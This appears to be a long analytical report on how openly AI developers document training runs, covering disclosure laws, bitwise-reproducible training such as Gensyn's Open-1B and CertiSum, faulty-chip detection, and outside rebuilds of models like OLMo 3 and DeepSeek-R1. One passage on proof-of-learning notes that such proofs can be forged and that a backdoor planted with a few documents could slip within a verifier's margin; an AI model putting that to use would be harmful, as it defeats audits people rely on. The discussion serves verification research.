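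IBM and the business software company Writer were also the only developers to give the cost of a model. IBM estimated that a model in its Granite 3 family cost $10 million: $4 million to process data, $2 million to search for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and the experiments for it. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research. IBM's 20% for the final pretraining run is close to the shares that Denain and Wu found at much larger developers. Writer apparently spent about 80% of its budget on the final run, but two small models aren't enough to establish a typical share.

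The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two editions are not directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several stricter. Individual cases are better evidence that disclosure has declined. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but withheld the figure for its next model in 2025. The 2025 edition also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

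A developer could also gain many points by publishing policies and statistics that wouldn't help an engineer repeat the training. The team awards one point each for publishing training code, describing the data well enough to replicate it, and publishing terms of use. No indicator covers crashes, restarts or settings changed during a run.

### What the law requires

Several laws now oblige developers to put some of this in writing:

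| Law | What developers must document | Who receives it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Design choices, training methods, data sources and selection, compute, training time, energy, tests | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, information for users of the model | Capabilities, limits and how to integrate the model | Companies that build products on it | 2 August 2025 |
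| EU AI Act, training summary | The content used for training, on an official template | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, serious incidents | The public; incidents go to the state's emergency services office | 1 January 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | High-level description of training datasets | The public | 1 January 2026 |
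| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and serious incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | 1 January 2027 |

Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to keep their documentation for ten years after releasing a model. A developer of a free and open-source model doesn't have to prepare the first two kinds of document unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁴ for pretraining, and LongCat-2.0, at 1.0 × 10²⁵, are both close to that threshold. Whether such a model loses the exemption may depend on compute records that only its developer has.

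The documents can contain little detail. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek entered "N/A" for the hardware and software required and referred readers to the card on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Those entries concern running the model, so full answers would not have shown how DeepSeek trained it.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require them to publish training compute, chips or code. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish only a high-level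 summary of their training data.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version legislators first passed would also have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have been closer to a proper record of a training run, but they would have covered only testing.

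Only the EU's technical documentation covers much of the first table in this section, but it omits logs, software versions, checkpoints and manual interventions. Regulators wrote these laws to learn about risk and copyright, so a developer could comply with all of them and still be unable to train its next model.

### Why developers keep the details to themselves

Competition is the most obvious reason. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies spending heavily on compute deliberately keep quiet about it because they see it as an advantage over rivals. In June 2026 Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in the Fable 5 system card where Anthropic said it had limited Claude's usefulness for "building pretraining pipelines" and other frontier development work. A company that limits its product's help with such work is unlikely to publish its own training recipe.

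Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that disclosure is mostly a company's own choice. IBM's score is weak evidence that companies can compete without secrecy, because IBM published the details of a $10 million model, which would be of little help to a rival planning a billion-dollar run. DeepSeek is a better example because it has published designs, settings and training difficulties while remaining among the strongest open-weight developers. Other companies now use its methods. Openness may have hurt DeepSeek in some ways, but it did not stop the company from training new models.

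Some developers also argue that publishing details could help criminals or hostile states. That is a reasonable objection to publishing full instructions for training a dangerous model, but a weak one to publishing total compute, the number of chips or the energy used, because nobody could learn how to train a model from those figures. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their parameters from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

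The risk of lawsuits is probably developers' strongest reason for keeping their data sources secret. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copying their work, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A detailed public list of sources would make it easier for future plaintiffs to find copied work. The counterargument is that people whose work went into a model have a fair claim to know, and that a court can order a developer to hand over its records anyway. Legal risk may also discourage staff from writing things down, which would leave both the developer and the public with poorer records.

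Confidential disclosure would answer many of these objections. A developer could deposit its code, logs and data records with a regulator or an independent custodian, who would open them only if the company shut down or stopped releasing models. No law in the table requires this, so if a closed developer failed now, its records would probably go to whoever bought its assets.

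## Can a training run be repeated exactly?

Even if a custodian held a complete record of a closed developer's code, logs and data, a successor that repeated the whole training run would almost certainly end up with different parameters. The new model might perform about as well, which may be enough for a successor that wants a better model rather than the same one. But engineers can use exact repetition to tell a hardware fault from harmless noise, and outsiders can use it to check that a released model came from the data and recipe its developer published.

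### Why the same recipe gives different parameters

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

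The same thing happens in the 32-bit format that chips commonly use to add up products. Above 16,777,216, that format can't represent every whole number. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 comes to 16,777,216 if the chip adds from left to right, but 16,777,218 if it adds the ones first.

A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the partial sums in different patterns. Changing the number of GPUs changes the split again. Some kernels add numbers in whatever order their threads finish, so even two runs on one machine can differ. Donaghy and colleagues describe four other causes:

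- **Multiply-add instructions.** A chip can compute a × b + c as one instruction that rounds once, or as two that round twice. With three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two.
- **Tiny numbers.** Apple's GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with exactly zero. Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
- **Random draws.** Training starts from random parameters, and each platform has its own random-number generator. The same seed gives different numbers on different platforms.
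- **Data order.** The order of the text can depend on the number of GPUs.

Each difference is usually in the last digit, but it can grow because every training step starts from the result of the one before. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns of one small experiment with the same seed differed by up to about 0.02 nats, the unit of a language model's prediction error. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which the accuracy of identical training runs varied by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on single categories by up to 52.4%. Average scores can therefore hide large changes. According to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, two versions of an operator could give training errors within 0.001 of each other and benchmark scores more than five percentage points apart.

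Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, split an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

### Repeating a run on the same machine or on another

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger because it also requires the result to be identical, to the last bit, on different hardware. A training run can be deterministic on its own GPUs and still give a different result on another company's chips.

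Developers don't use these words consistently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, calls a run reproducible if fixed seeds give the same trajectory on the same hardware and software. When a technical report describes its training as "reproducible", the word may therefore mean much less than it does for Donaghy and colleagues.

Most frameworks have a deterministic mode, but *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of debugging at ByteDance, describes the modes in PyTorch and TensorFlow as best-effort. For its PaLM models, Google built a pipeline that gave identical results when engineers resumed from any checkpoint. To do this it had to constrain the whole hardware and software stack, and *OpGuard* warns that a single library upgrade can break such an arrangement. Even with a deterministic pipeline, a developer can therefore no longer repeat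 a run exactly once it has retired the chips or updated the drivers.

### How Gensyn trained Open-1B

Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026 and describes it as the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and Gensyn pretrained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. By the formula 6 × N × D, that is more than 100,000 times less compute than Grok 4 took. The company removed each source of variation in turn:

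1. **Order of operations.** RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, adds numbers in one fixed order on every kind of chip. It always multiplies and adds in two separate steps. It also turns tiny numbers into zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so anyway and the other chips can copy them.
2. **Random numbers.** An ordinary generator produces each number from the one before it. Open-1B's generator calculates the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so it doesn't matter which chip does the work or how the software divides it.
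3. **Data order.** The seed and the list of data files determine the fixed stream of text, which the software cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The software gives out the windows in rotation, so window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a group of 48 and to GPU 4 in a group of eight. Its contents and its place in the training are the same in both.
4. **Communication.** At each step the GPUs add up their gradients, which are the corrections that each proposes to the parameters. Nvidia's communication library normally picks the order of this sum to suit the cluster. In Open-1B, the eight GPUs in a server always add in ascending order, and the servers then combine their totals in fixed pairs. Even the final average needed care, because processors divide directly while Nvidia's GPUs multiply by a reciprocal, and the two answers can differ in the last digit.
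5. **Records.** After every step, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of its input changes. The hash covers the data, gradients, parameters and optimizer state. Gensyn also published a checkpoint for every 100 steps.
6. **Audit.** An auditor loads a checkpoint onto one machine, which does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the gradients in the same order and updates the parameters. If the result matches the published hash, the step happened as Gensyn described it. The audit software runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

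No single machine could replay the whole run in a reasonable time. A single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 880 days for all 80,957, at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server. They therefore want many independent auditors to check different steps. The stretch between two checkpoints is a natural share for one auditor. Each stretch would take an H100 about 25 hours, and the run has about 810 of them.

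There is some evidence that the method works in practice. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart, the cluster repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared the new hashes with the old ones to validate the restart. This tested whether the same cluster could repeat its own steps, which is easier than repeating them on other hardware. Rhyner and colleagues note that the Open-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices.

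Auditors also have to trust RepOps, a proprietary library. If it made the same mistake on every chip, the hashes would still match. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method. According to Gensyn's *Verde*, the company runs a market where people rent out computers for machine learning, and buyers need a way to check work done on strangers' machines.

### What exactness cost

Training Open-1B took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs. The same GPUs could have processed the text in about four days using ordinary PyTorch in 16-bit arithmetic.

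Most of the difference comes from the fixed order of operations, which prevents the chips from working most efficiently. On six servers, PyTorch ran 5.2 times as fast as Gensyn's software, and utilization was 27% for PyTorch and about 5% for Gensyn. Calculating the hash added about six seconds to each step, for a typical total of 28 seconds, and increased the gap to 6.7 times. Gensyn thinks it can remove nearly all of the hashing time by doing that work on the GPUs.

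The deterministic version of the sum between servers took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's with two servers and 3.54 times as long with six. Part of that increase is because six is not a power of two, and the fixed pairing works best when the number of servers is. Only a test on a much larger cluster could show how the slowdown grows from there.

The slowdown also affected the model. Gensyn trained in 8-bit because its reproducible 16-bit software was about 1.6 times slower still, and by the end the training error differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run. The company could also afford to train on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

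### Making the order irrelevant

Two months later, Rhyner and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Nvidia found a more efficient method. Their software, CertiSum, lets the order in which numbers are added vary and checks whether it could have affected the result.

CertiSum relies on the fact that numbers in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, have so few digits that the products in a sum are all whole multiples of a common unit. The chip adds the products in a 32-bit format that represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If the sizes of the products, ignoring minus signs, add up to fewer than 16,777,216 units, no partial sum needs rounding, so adding them in any order gives the same answer. CertiSum estimates an upper limit on that total from statistics it collects while converting the numbers to 4-bit. When the limit is low enough, it keeps the chip's fast result.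 Otherwise it recalculates the sum exactly. On educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more digits than the 32-bit format has.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, and the parameters and optimizer state were identical to the last bit. With the chipmakers' standard software, the training errors on the two chips differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code. In another test, the team changed the number of GPUs and how they shared the work every 40 steps, and the numbers still matched those of a single GPU.

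At the larger input sizes, CertiSum took 12–61% longer per step than 4-bit training that made no attempt at exactness. In those tests it was about as fast as ordinary 16-bit training or up to 1.24 times faster. This slowdown is much smaller than Gensyn's, but CertiSum was tested for only 200 steps on at most four GPUs, a much smaller test than Open-1B. Each step was also 16–22% slower on computer code than on web text, because the software had to recalculate more of the sums.

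### Finding faulty chips

Few developers would accept even a 12% slowdown just so that outsiders could check their work. Developers have a more immediate reason to want exactly repeatable results: finding silent data corruption, the arithmetic errors that chips make without warning. In the job on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues studied, numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total.

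Meituan used determinism to catch these errors while it trained LongCat-Flash in 2025. From time to time, a chip repeated a calculation it had just done and compared the two answers bit by bit. The engineers chose the backward pass of attention, the operation they had found most sensitive to such faults. Any difference pointed to a possible fault because the software was deterministic; otherwise, even a healthy chip could give two different answers. The engineers could adjust how often the check ran, since more frequent checks gave more coverage but took more computing time.

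Meituan had to rewrite several kernels to make deterministic training fast enough to be practical. Its deterministic attention kernel ran at 95% of the speed of the ordinary one. For another operation, which collects gradients from scattered places, the default deterministic method was up to 50 times slower, and a new algorithm removed the slowdown. Meituan could then rerun any training step on a cluster of tens of thousands of chips and get the same training error to the last bit.

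A chip that makes the same mistake every time would pass Meituan's test, because both answers would be wrong in the same way. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that avoids this problem by running the same short training job on different servers and comparing the results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes hash checks during training that exposed defective GPUs. One faulty machine had been used in earlier runs and caused only subtle symptoms. The checks also uncovered software bugs, including some that made copies of the model diverge.

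Exact comparison can find software faults too. In one of ByteDance's runs on about a thousand GPUs, an alert went off after 3,000 steps, and expert engineers investigated for five days without progress. The cause was a kernel that occasionally corrupted a few rows of numbers on one GPU. Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard to find such faults. It fingerprints the numbers going into and out of each main operation in two runs, compares the fingerprints, and reports the first place where they differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose 20 production bugs, in minutes rather than days. A lighter version that only looks for silent corruption caught more than 21 cases and slowed training by about 1%, compared with 25–45% for the usual debugging mode.

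OpGuard holds harmless sources of variation constant, such as seeds, data order and the order in which values are summed across GPUs, and treats any remaining difference as a likely bug. It doesn't make everything deterministic, which Zhou and colleagues consider rarely practical in production. It can still miss faults. One failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine.

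Comparisons like these would also help a developer move to new chips. Engineers now have to allow for rounding differences when they test a new kernel against the old one, so they can miss a bug whose effects are equally small. If correct kernels gave identical results on both chips, any difference would indicate a bug.

### Checks that allow a margin of error

Researchers were trying to verify training runs before anyone could repeat one exactly across different chips. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a developer proves that it did the computation behind a model by handing over the training data, checkpoints saved at regular intervals, and a list of which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results.

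The verifier's chips may round numbers differently, so its results may not exactly match the developer's even if the developer is honest. The verifier therefore has to accept any result within a chosen threshold. Too strict a threshold rejects honest developers, but loosening it gives a dishonest developer more room to alter the model or invent a training history. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon showed ways to forge these proofs.

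A later method, proof-of-training-data, aims to show which data a developer used. Donaghy and colleagues classify both methods as heuristics that give only probabilistic assurance. They are most worried about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. An attacker can plant one with a few documents, and the effect on the parameters could fall within the threshold.

Exact replay removes the threshold, but it gives certainty only about the steps that auditors replay. If they checked a random 1% of Open-1B's steps and Gensyn had tampered with one step, they would have a 1% chance of catching it. If Gensyn had tampered with 100 steps, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. Certainty about the whole run takes about as much computation as the training itself.

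### Could a frontier developer do this?

| Method | What can change without changing the numbers | Measured slowdown | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's deterministic mode, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Nothing | 2% | — |
| LongCat-Flash | Not reported | About 5% on one main operation | Tens of thousands of chips, over 20 trillion tokens |
| Open-1B | Type of chip; number of GPUs, by design | 5.2 times slower, or 6.7 with hashing | 48 GPUs, 400 billion tokens |
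| CertiSum | Chipmaker, number of GPUs, division of work | 12–61% | Up to 4 GPUs, 200 steps |

A frontier developer could probably afford to train deterministically on its own cluster, since Meituan trained a large model that way in 30 days. Bitwise reproducibility would be much more expensive. The 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP run estimated earlier at about $1.3 billion would cost $6.8 billion with Open-1B's slowdown. With CertiSum's slowdown, it would cost an extra $150 million to $790 million, assuming the slowdown stayed the same on 100,000 GPUs, which nobody has tested.

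Failures also complicate a replay. In the method Salpekar and colleagues developed for 100,000 GPUs, groups of GPUs drop out and rejoin during training. An exact replay would need a record of every exit and return, because each one changes which gradients are summed.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pretraining, because the model generates much of its own training data. One different token can change the rest of an answer, and the model then trains on different text in the next update. Rhyner and colleagues ran a model in ordinary 4-bit arithmetic and asked it 32 questions, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four on four GPUs. All 32 answers changed, but none changed when they used CertiSum.

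Reinforcement learning has also been made exact in small experiments. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with text-generation and training software whose results matched bit for bit. When the two used different kernels, the model earned lower rewards over 100 steps, so exactness may improve training as well as make it easier to check. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating a whole experiment on a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

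When a model trains in a live environment, more than the arithmetic can vary. An agent may search the web, run a program that sometimes times out, or question another company's model, and the same request may get a different reply a month later. A developer could record every reply and replay training from the recordings. An auditor could then confirm that the parameters followed from the recordings, but not that the recordings were genuine. Gensyn's audit of Open-1B avoided this problem because it covered only pretraining. Reflection AI used more than twice as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a similar audit of its model Beam would leave out most of the training.

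A run can also be repeated exactly and still depend on choices that nobody disclosed. Replaying it shows that a given dataset and recipe produce a given model, but not why the developer chose that data, what it removed beforehand, or whether another model wrote some of the text. Donaghy and colleagues accept this limit, saying that an audit won't remove a model's biases but will tell an auditor exactly which data those biases could have come from.

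The hashes also cover only the released run, which was not Gensyn's first attempt. In an earlier one, the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens because a fault in the 8-bit attention code set some of them to zero. Another test became unstable after about 2,000 steps because of the way the model learned its 8-bit scales. The engineers fixed both problems before the final run, so an auditor could replay all 80,957 steps without learning about either failure. A team that wanted to build a larger model with the same method would need to know about both. Gensyn described them in its paper, but the audit did not require it to.

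## Can others rebuild a comparable model from what is published?

An auditor who replays Open-1B's training gets a bit-for-bit copy of the model. Most people who want to rebuild a model would settle for one that performs about as well. They might *rerun* a recipe that a developer has released in full and check that the new model behaves like the original. If the developer never published the data or the code, they might try to *match* the model with a recipe of their own. Or they might try to *reach the frontier*, using public knowledge to train a model as good as the best of the day. Outsiders have rerun released recipes and matched small and mid-sized models, but none of the projects described here has reached the frontier.

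### Rerunning OLMo 3

Repeating a model's training run requires the original data and code. Outsiders cannot do this for Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek's models because the companies have not published both, but Ai2 has done so for OLMo 3. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 7-billion-parameter version again from scratch on Google's TPUs, with different software from what Ai2 had used on Nvidia's H100s. The new model matched the original on training error and on measurements that used material outside the training data. Utilization reached 57.4% on the TPUs, compared with about 43% in Ai2's run on the H100s.

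The Google engineers had unusual help from Ai2, which is listed among the authors. They could compare their run with Ai2's released logs and checkpoints at each stage and so catch mistakes early. The rerun covered pretraining and the short stage after it, but not reinforcement learning. It was also small, at about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D, and the model it reproduced was already ten months old.

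Marin's 32-billion-parameter model should allow the same test, because its public record stayed complete through restarts, a design change and a move to another generation of TPU, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

### Fully open models against open-weight ones

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with other fully open models and with open-weight models whose training data is secret. The scores below are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Each score is an average over a group of tests.

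| Model | Release | Maths | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | Fully open | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin 32B | Fully open | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| K2-V2 70B (LLM360) | Fully open | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Open-weight | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |

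OLMo 3 comes close to Qwen 2.5 on maths and to Llama 3.1 on maths and code, but those two models were more than a year old when Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025. The table also slightly favours OLMo 3, because Ai2 used these groups of tests to guide development. On maths problems that Ai2 had held out, OLMo 3 scored 29.6 and Qwen 2.5 scored 40.7. Ettinger and colleagues call their models the strongest fully open family, but the K2-V2 checkpoint in the table, which LLM360 uploaded two months after OLMo 3, scores much higher on maths.

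Post-training narrowed the gap with newer rivals. Ai2's reasoning model, OLMo 3.1 Think, beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B by 78.1 to 70.9 on a 2025 maths competition and by 68.1 to 37.3 on a test of following instructions. Qwen 3 led by 90.2 to 83.3 on programming and by 67.3 to 57.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OLMo 3 came out about seven months after Qwen 3, so this counts as a partial match with a short delay. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by one of the model's authors, says that fully open projects have to be competitive to survive and cannot just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

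Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, from October 2026, is the strongest recent model in this group. It has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and Nvidia released the pretraining and post-training datasets and the recipes along with the parameters. It scored 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test on which Meituan listed 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test set-ups may differ, but the model is clearly behind the frontier. Repeating the training from scratch would also take a long time. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that Nvidia started from an earlier 120-billion-parameter model and distilled a larger one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, into it over a trillion tokens, so a group would have to train both of those models first or use Nvidia's versions.

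The other projects have continued in different directions. The Swiss team behind Apertus trained its 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens and released it as version 1.5, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Marin moved to much larger mixture-of-experts models. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of five small models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints and logs for researchers who study how models learn. Ai2 is also preparing a new generation of OLMo. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the open software behind it, which Ai2 designed for mixture-of-experts models of up to about a trillion parameters.

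### The race to rebuild DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a description of its method in January 2025, but not the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing parts. Hugging Face and many other groups collected answers that R1 had written and trained smaller models to imitate them. This distillation quickly produced useful small models, but it required R1, so it could not show that anyone could build R1 without it.

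A stricter attempt did not use R1's answers. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 47% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school maths competition. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a score of 30% from applying GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek had described, to the same starting model. After a series of changes, such as skipping questions that the model always answered correctly or always got wrong, the score reached 50% with about half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

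The published description was therefore not enough for a straightforward copy, though a capable team worked around the missing details in less than two months. The match covered only one maths test and a model about a twentieth of R1's size, and the team started from a model that Alibaba had already pretrained.

### Qwen2-1.5B for under $5,090

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, includes the pretraining. The group set out to match Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for less than $5,090, using RTX 5090s, which are graphics cards for gaming PCs. Alibaba never released Qwen2's data, so the group had to write its own training recipe.

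The model has about 2 billion parameters and copies the published design of a later Qwen model with one change. The group pretrained it in two phases on public web text, code and maths, with most of the arithmetic in 8-bit:

| Version | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 439 billion tokens on 24 GPUs | 480 billion tokens on 96 GPUs | 14,262 | $4,400 |
| Main | Same | 960 billion tokens on 96 GPUs | 22,514 | $6,900 |

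Across 15 tests, the cheaper version averages 55.5 and Qwen2-1.5B averages 55.1. Its lead comes from reasoning and knowledge. It trails on maths and code, 38.6 to 40.3, and on one programming test it solved 21% of the problems while Qwen2 solved 27%. The main version averages 57.8, clearly ahead of Qwen2 but about three points behind Qwen2.5-1.5B. The group therefore matched a two-year-old model on average, though not in every subject.

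The $4,400 covers one run of the finished recipe. It leaves out data preparation, small-scale experiments, failed runs, post-training, evaluation and salaries. Few companies rent out these cards, so the group estimated the price of $0.31 per GPU-hour by spreading the cost of its hardware and electricity over five years. By the paper's price list, renting H200s with the same peak 8-bit throughput would cost 2.7 times as much, which would put the main version near $19,000. That is still far less than the $719,000 that Luo and colleagues estimate for rerunning SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters that scores higher than Puro-2B.

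Even for this recipe, the paper omits the details of one change because of Nvidia's licence terms. The group modified Nvidia's driver software so that cards in different servers could exchange data directly, which more than doubled the speed of one communication test. Others can run the recipe with the standard driver, but more slowly.

### What is missing when a rebuild falls short

Compute explains part of OLMo 3's gap with Qwen 3. The two models are the same size, but Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens. OLMo 3.1 Think trails mostly on knowledge and science questions, where more training text should help, and does best on maths and instruction-following, where post-training matters more. DeepSeek also attributed the limited world knowledge of its V3.2 model to limited training compute.

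Apertus used about six times as many FLOP in training as OLMo 3, yet it scored 22 points lower on maths and 16 lower on code, so a lack of compute does not explain the gap. The choice of training data is a likely reason. The Apertus team gave a large share of its training text to languages other than English, which these tests barely measure, while Ai2 deliberately chose data for maths and code.

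Controlled comparisons also show that a small amount of well-chosen data can substantially improve a model. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on 65 billion tokens of code repositories, bug reports, build logs and records of AI agents at work, about 7% as much text as it had used for distillation. After identical further training, the model's score on one set of software tasks rose from 48.4% to 61.8%. Luo and colleagues raised Puro-2B's average by 1.2 points just by putting the better-rated text later in training, and by 1.8 points with two further changes late in the run. They estimate that getting the same improvement from more compute would have cost 2.4 times as much. Some test questions may have leaked into the later text and inflated the gain, but a smaller advantage remained after further training on data the group had checked for leaks.

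Reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks, tools and automatic graders on which a model practises, are probably harder to replace than text. Nvidia used 21 configurations of them and more than 1.2 million practice attempts for an earlier model, according to *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*. An outsider who has a finished model's parameters can use it to generate examples of good work, but cannot recover the graders or the reward models, which score answers that no program can check. None of these projects measured how much worse a model is when its builders lack a rival's environments or reward models, so their importance is a guess, though a reasonable one given how much compute now goes into reinforcement learning.

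The best evidence on missing experiments comes from Ai2 itself. For *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, changing only four details of the design. Each detail had appeared in Llama, Qwen or OLMo models, and most did little harm alone. Combining three or more cut scores on long documents by up to 47%, from 56.4 to 29.9, while tests on short texts showed almost no sign of the drop. OLMo 3's own way of normalizing numbers inside the model lowered scores by about six points.

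All of those designs were public, and Ai2 had published everything it knew about OLMo 3, but nobody outside Meta had the results of comparing the designs. Bertsch and colleagues needed more than 170,000 GPU-hours to get them, about 12% of the total used for OLMo 3 32B. A developer with a large archive of private experiments would have many such results, while a newcomer has to repeat each experiment or do without the result.

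Some of the knowledge needed to rebuild a model is about keeping training stable. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model called Trinity Large. In early runs, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The cause was a standard balancing method that always corrected by the same amount, however large the imbalance. Arcee wrote a better method and, because it was short of time, introduced five other stabilizing measures along with it. The final run went smoothly, but the company can't know how much each measure helped, so anyone copying its training method has to copy all six.

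Marin met a different problem when it scaled up. Wojdyla (2026) calculates in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that training a model with 535 billion parameters takes almost 8 tebibytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. It takes more than 40 of Nvidia's B200 chips just to hold that. The ready-made ways of splitting the model were too slow or too wasteful, so the team wrote its own kernel. It runs at 21.5% utilization and drops 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments because the expert is already full. With this kernel, Marin could train a model about 50% larger in total while keeping the same 23 billion active parameters. Marin published its solution to this problem, which closed developers have presumably also solved.

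Published work has also begun to cover predicting a large run's results from smaller runs. Shravan points out that the GPT-4 technical report revealed that OpenAI had forecast the model's performance this way, but not how. Marin now publishes such forecasts. In spring 2026, before a run of 10²³ FLOP began, it announced a predicted final training error of 2.252. The actual error was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

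Comparing OLMo 3 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released three months earlier, suggests how much the unpublished parts matter. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, about 1.5 times as many as OLMo 3. OpenAI reported a score of about 80% on GPQA, while OLMo 3.1 Think scored 57.5%. The difference in chip-hours is much too small to explain that gap. OpenAI's mixture-of-experts design, which anyone can copy, gets more from each chip-hour. The rest of the gap probably came from data, reinforcement learning and stronger in-house models to learn from, none of which OpenAI published.

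### OLMo 3's chip-hours at frontier size

The 56 days that Ai2 spent on OLMo 3 32B came to 1.38 million H100-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. The model trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens in all, so the formula gives its size as

6 × 32 billion × 5.8 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 450 times as much as OLMo 3. Multiplying OLMo 3's hours by 450 gives 620 million H100-hours, or about $1.2 billion. Ai2's cluster of 1,024 H100s would need nearly 70 years to supply that many hours.

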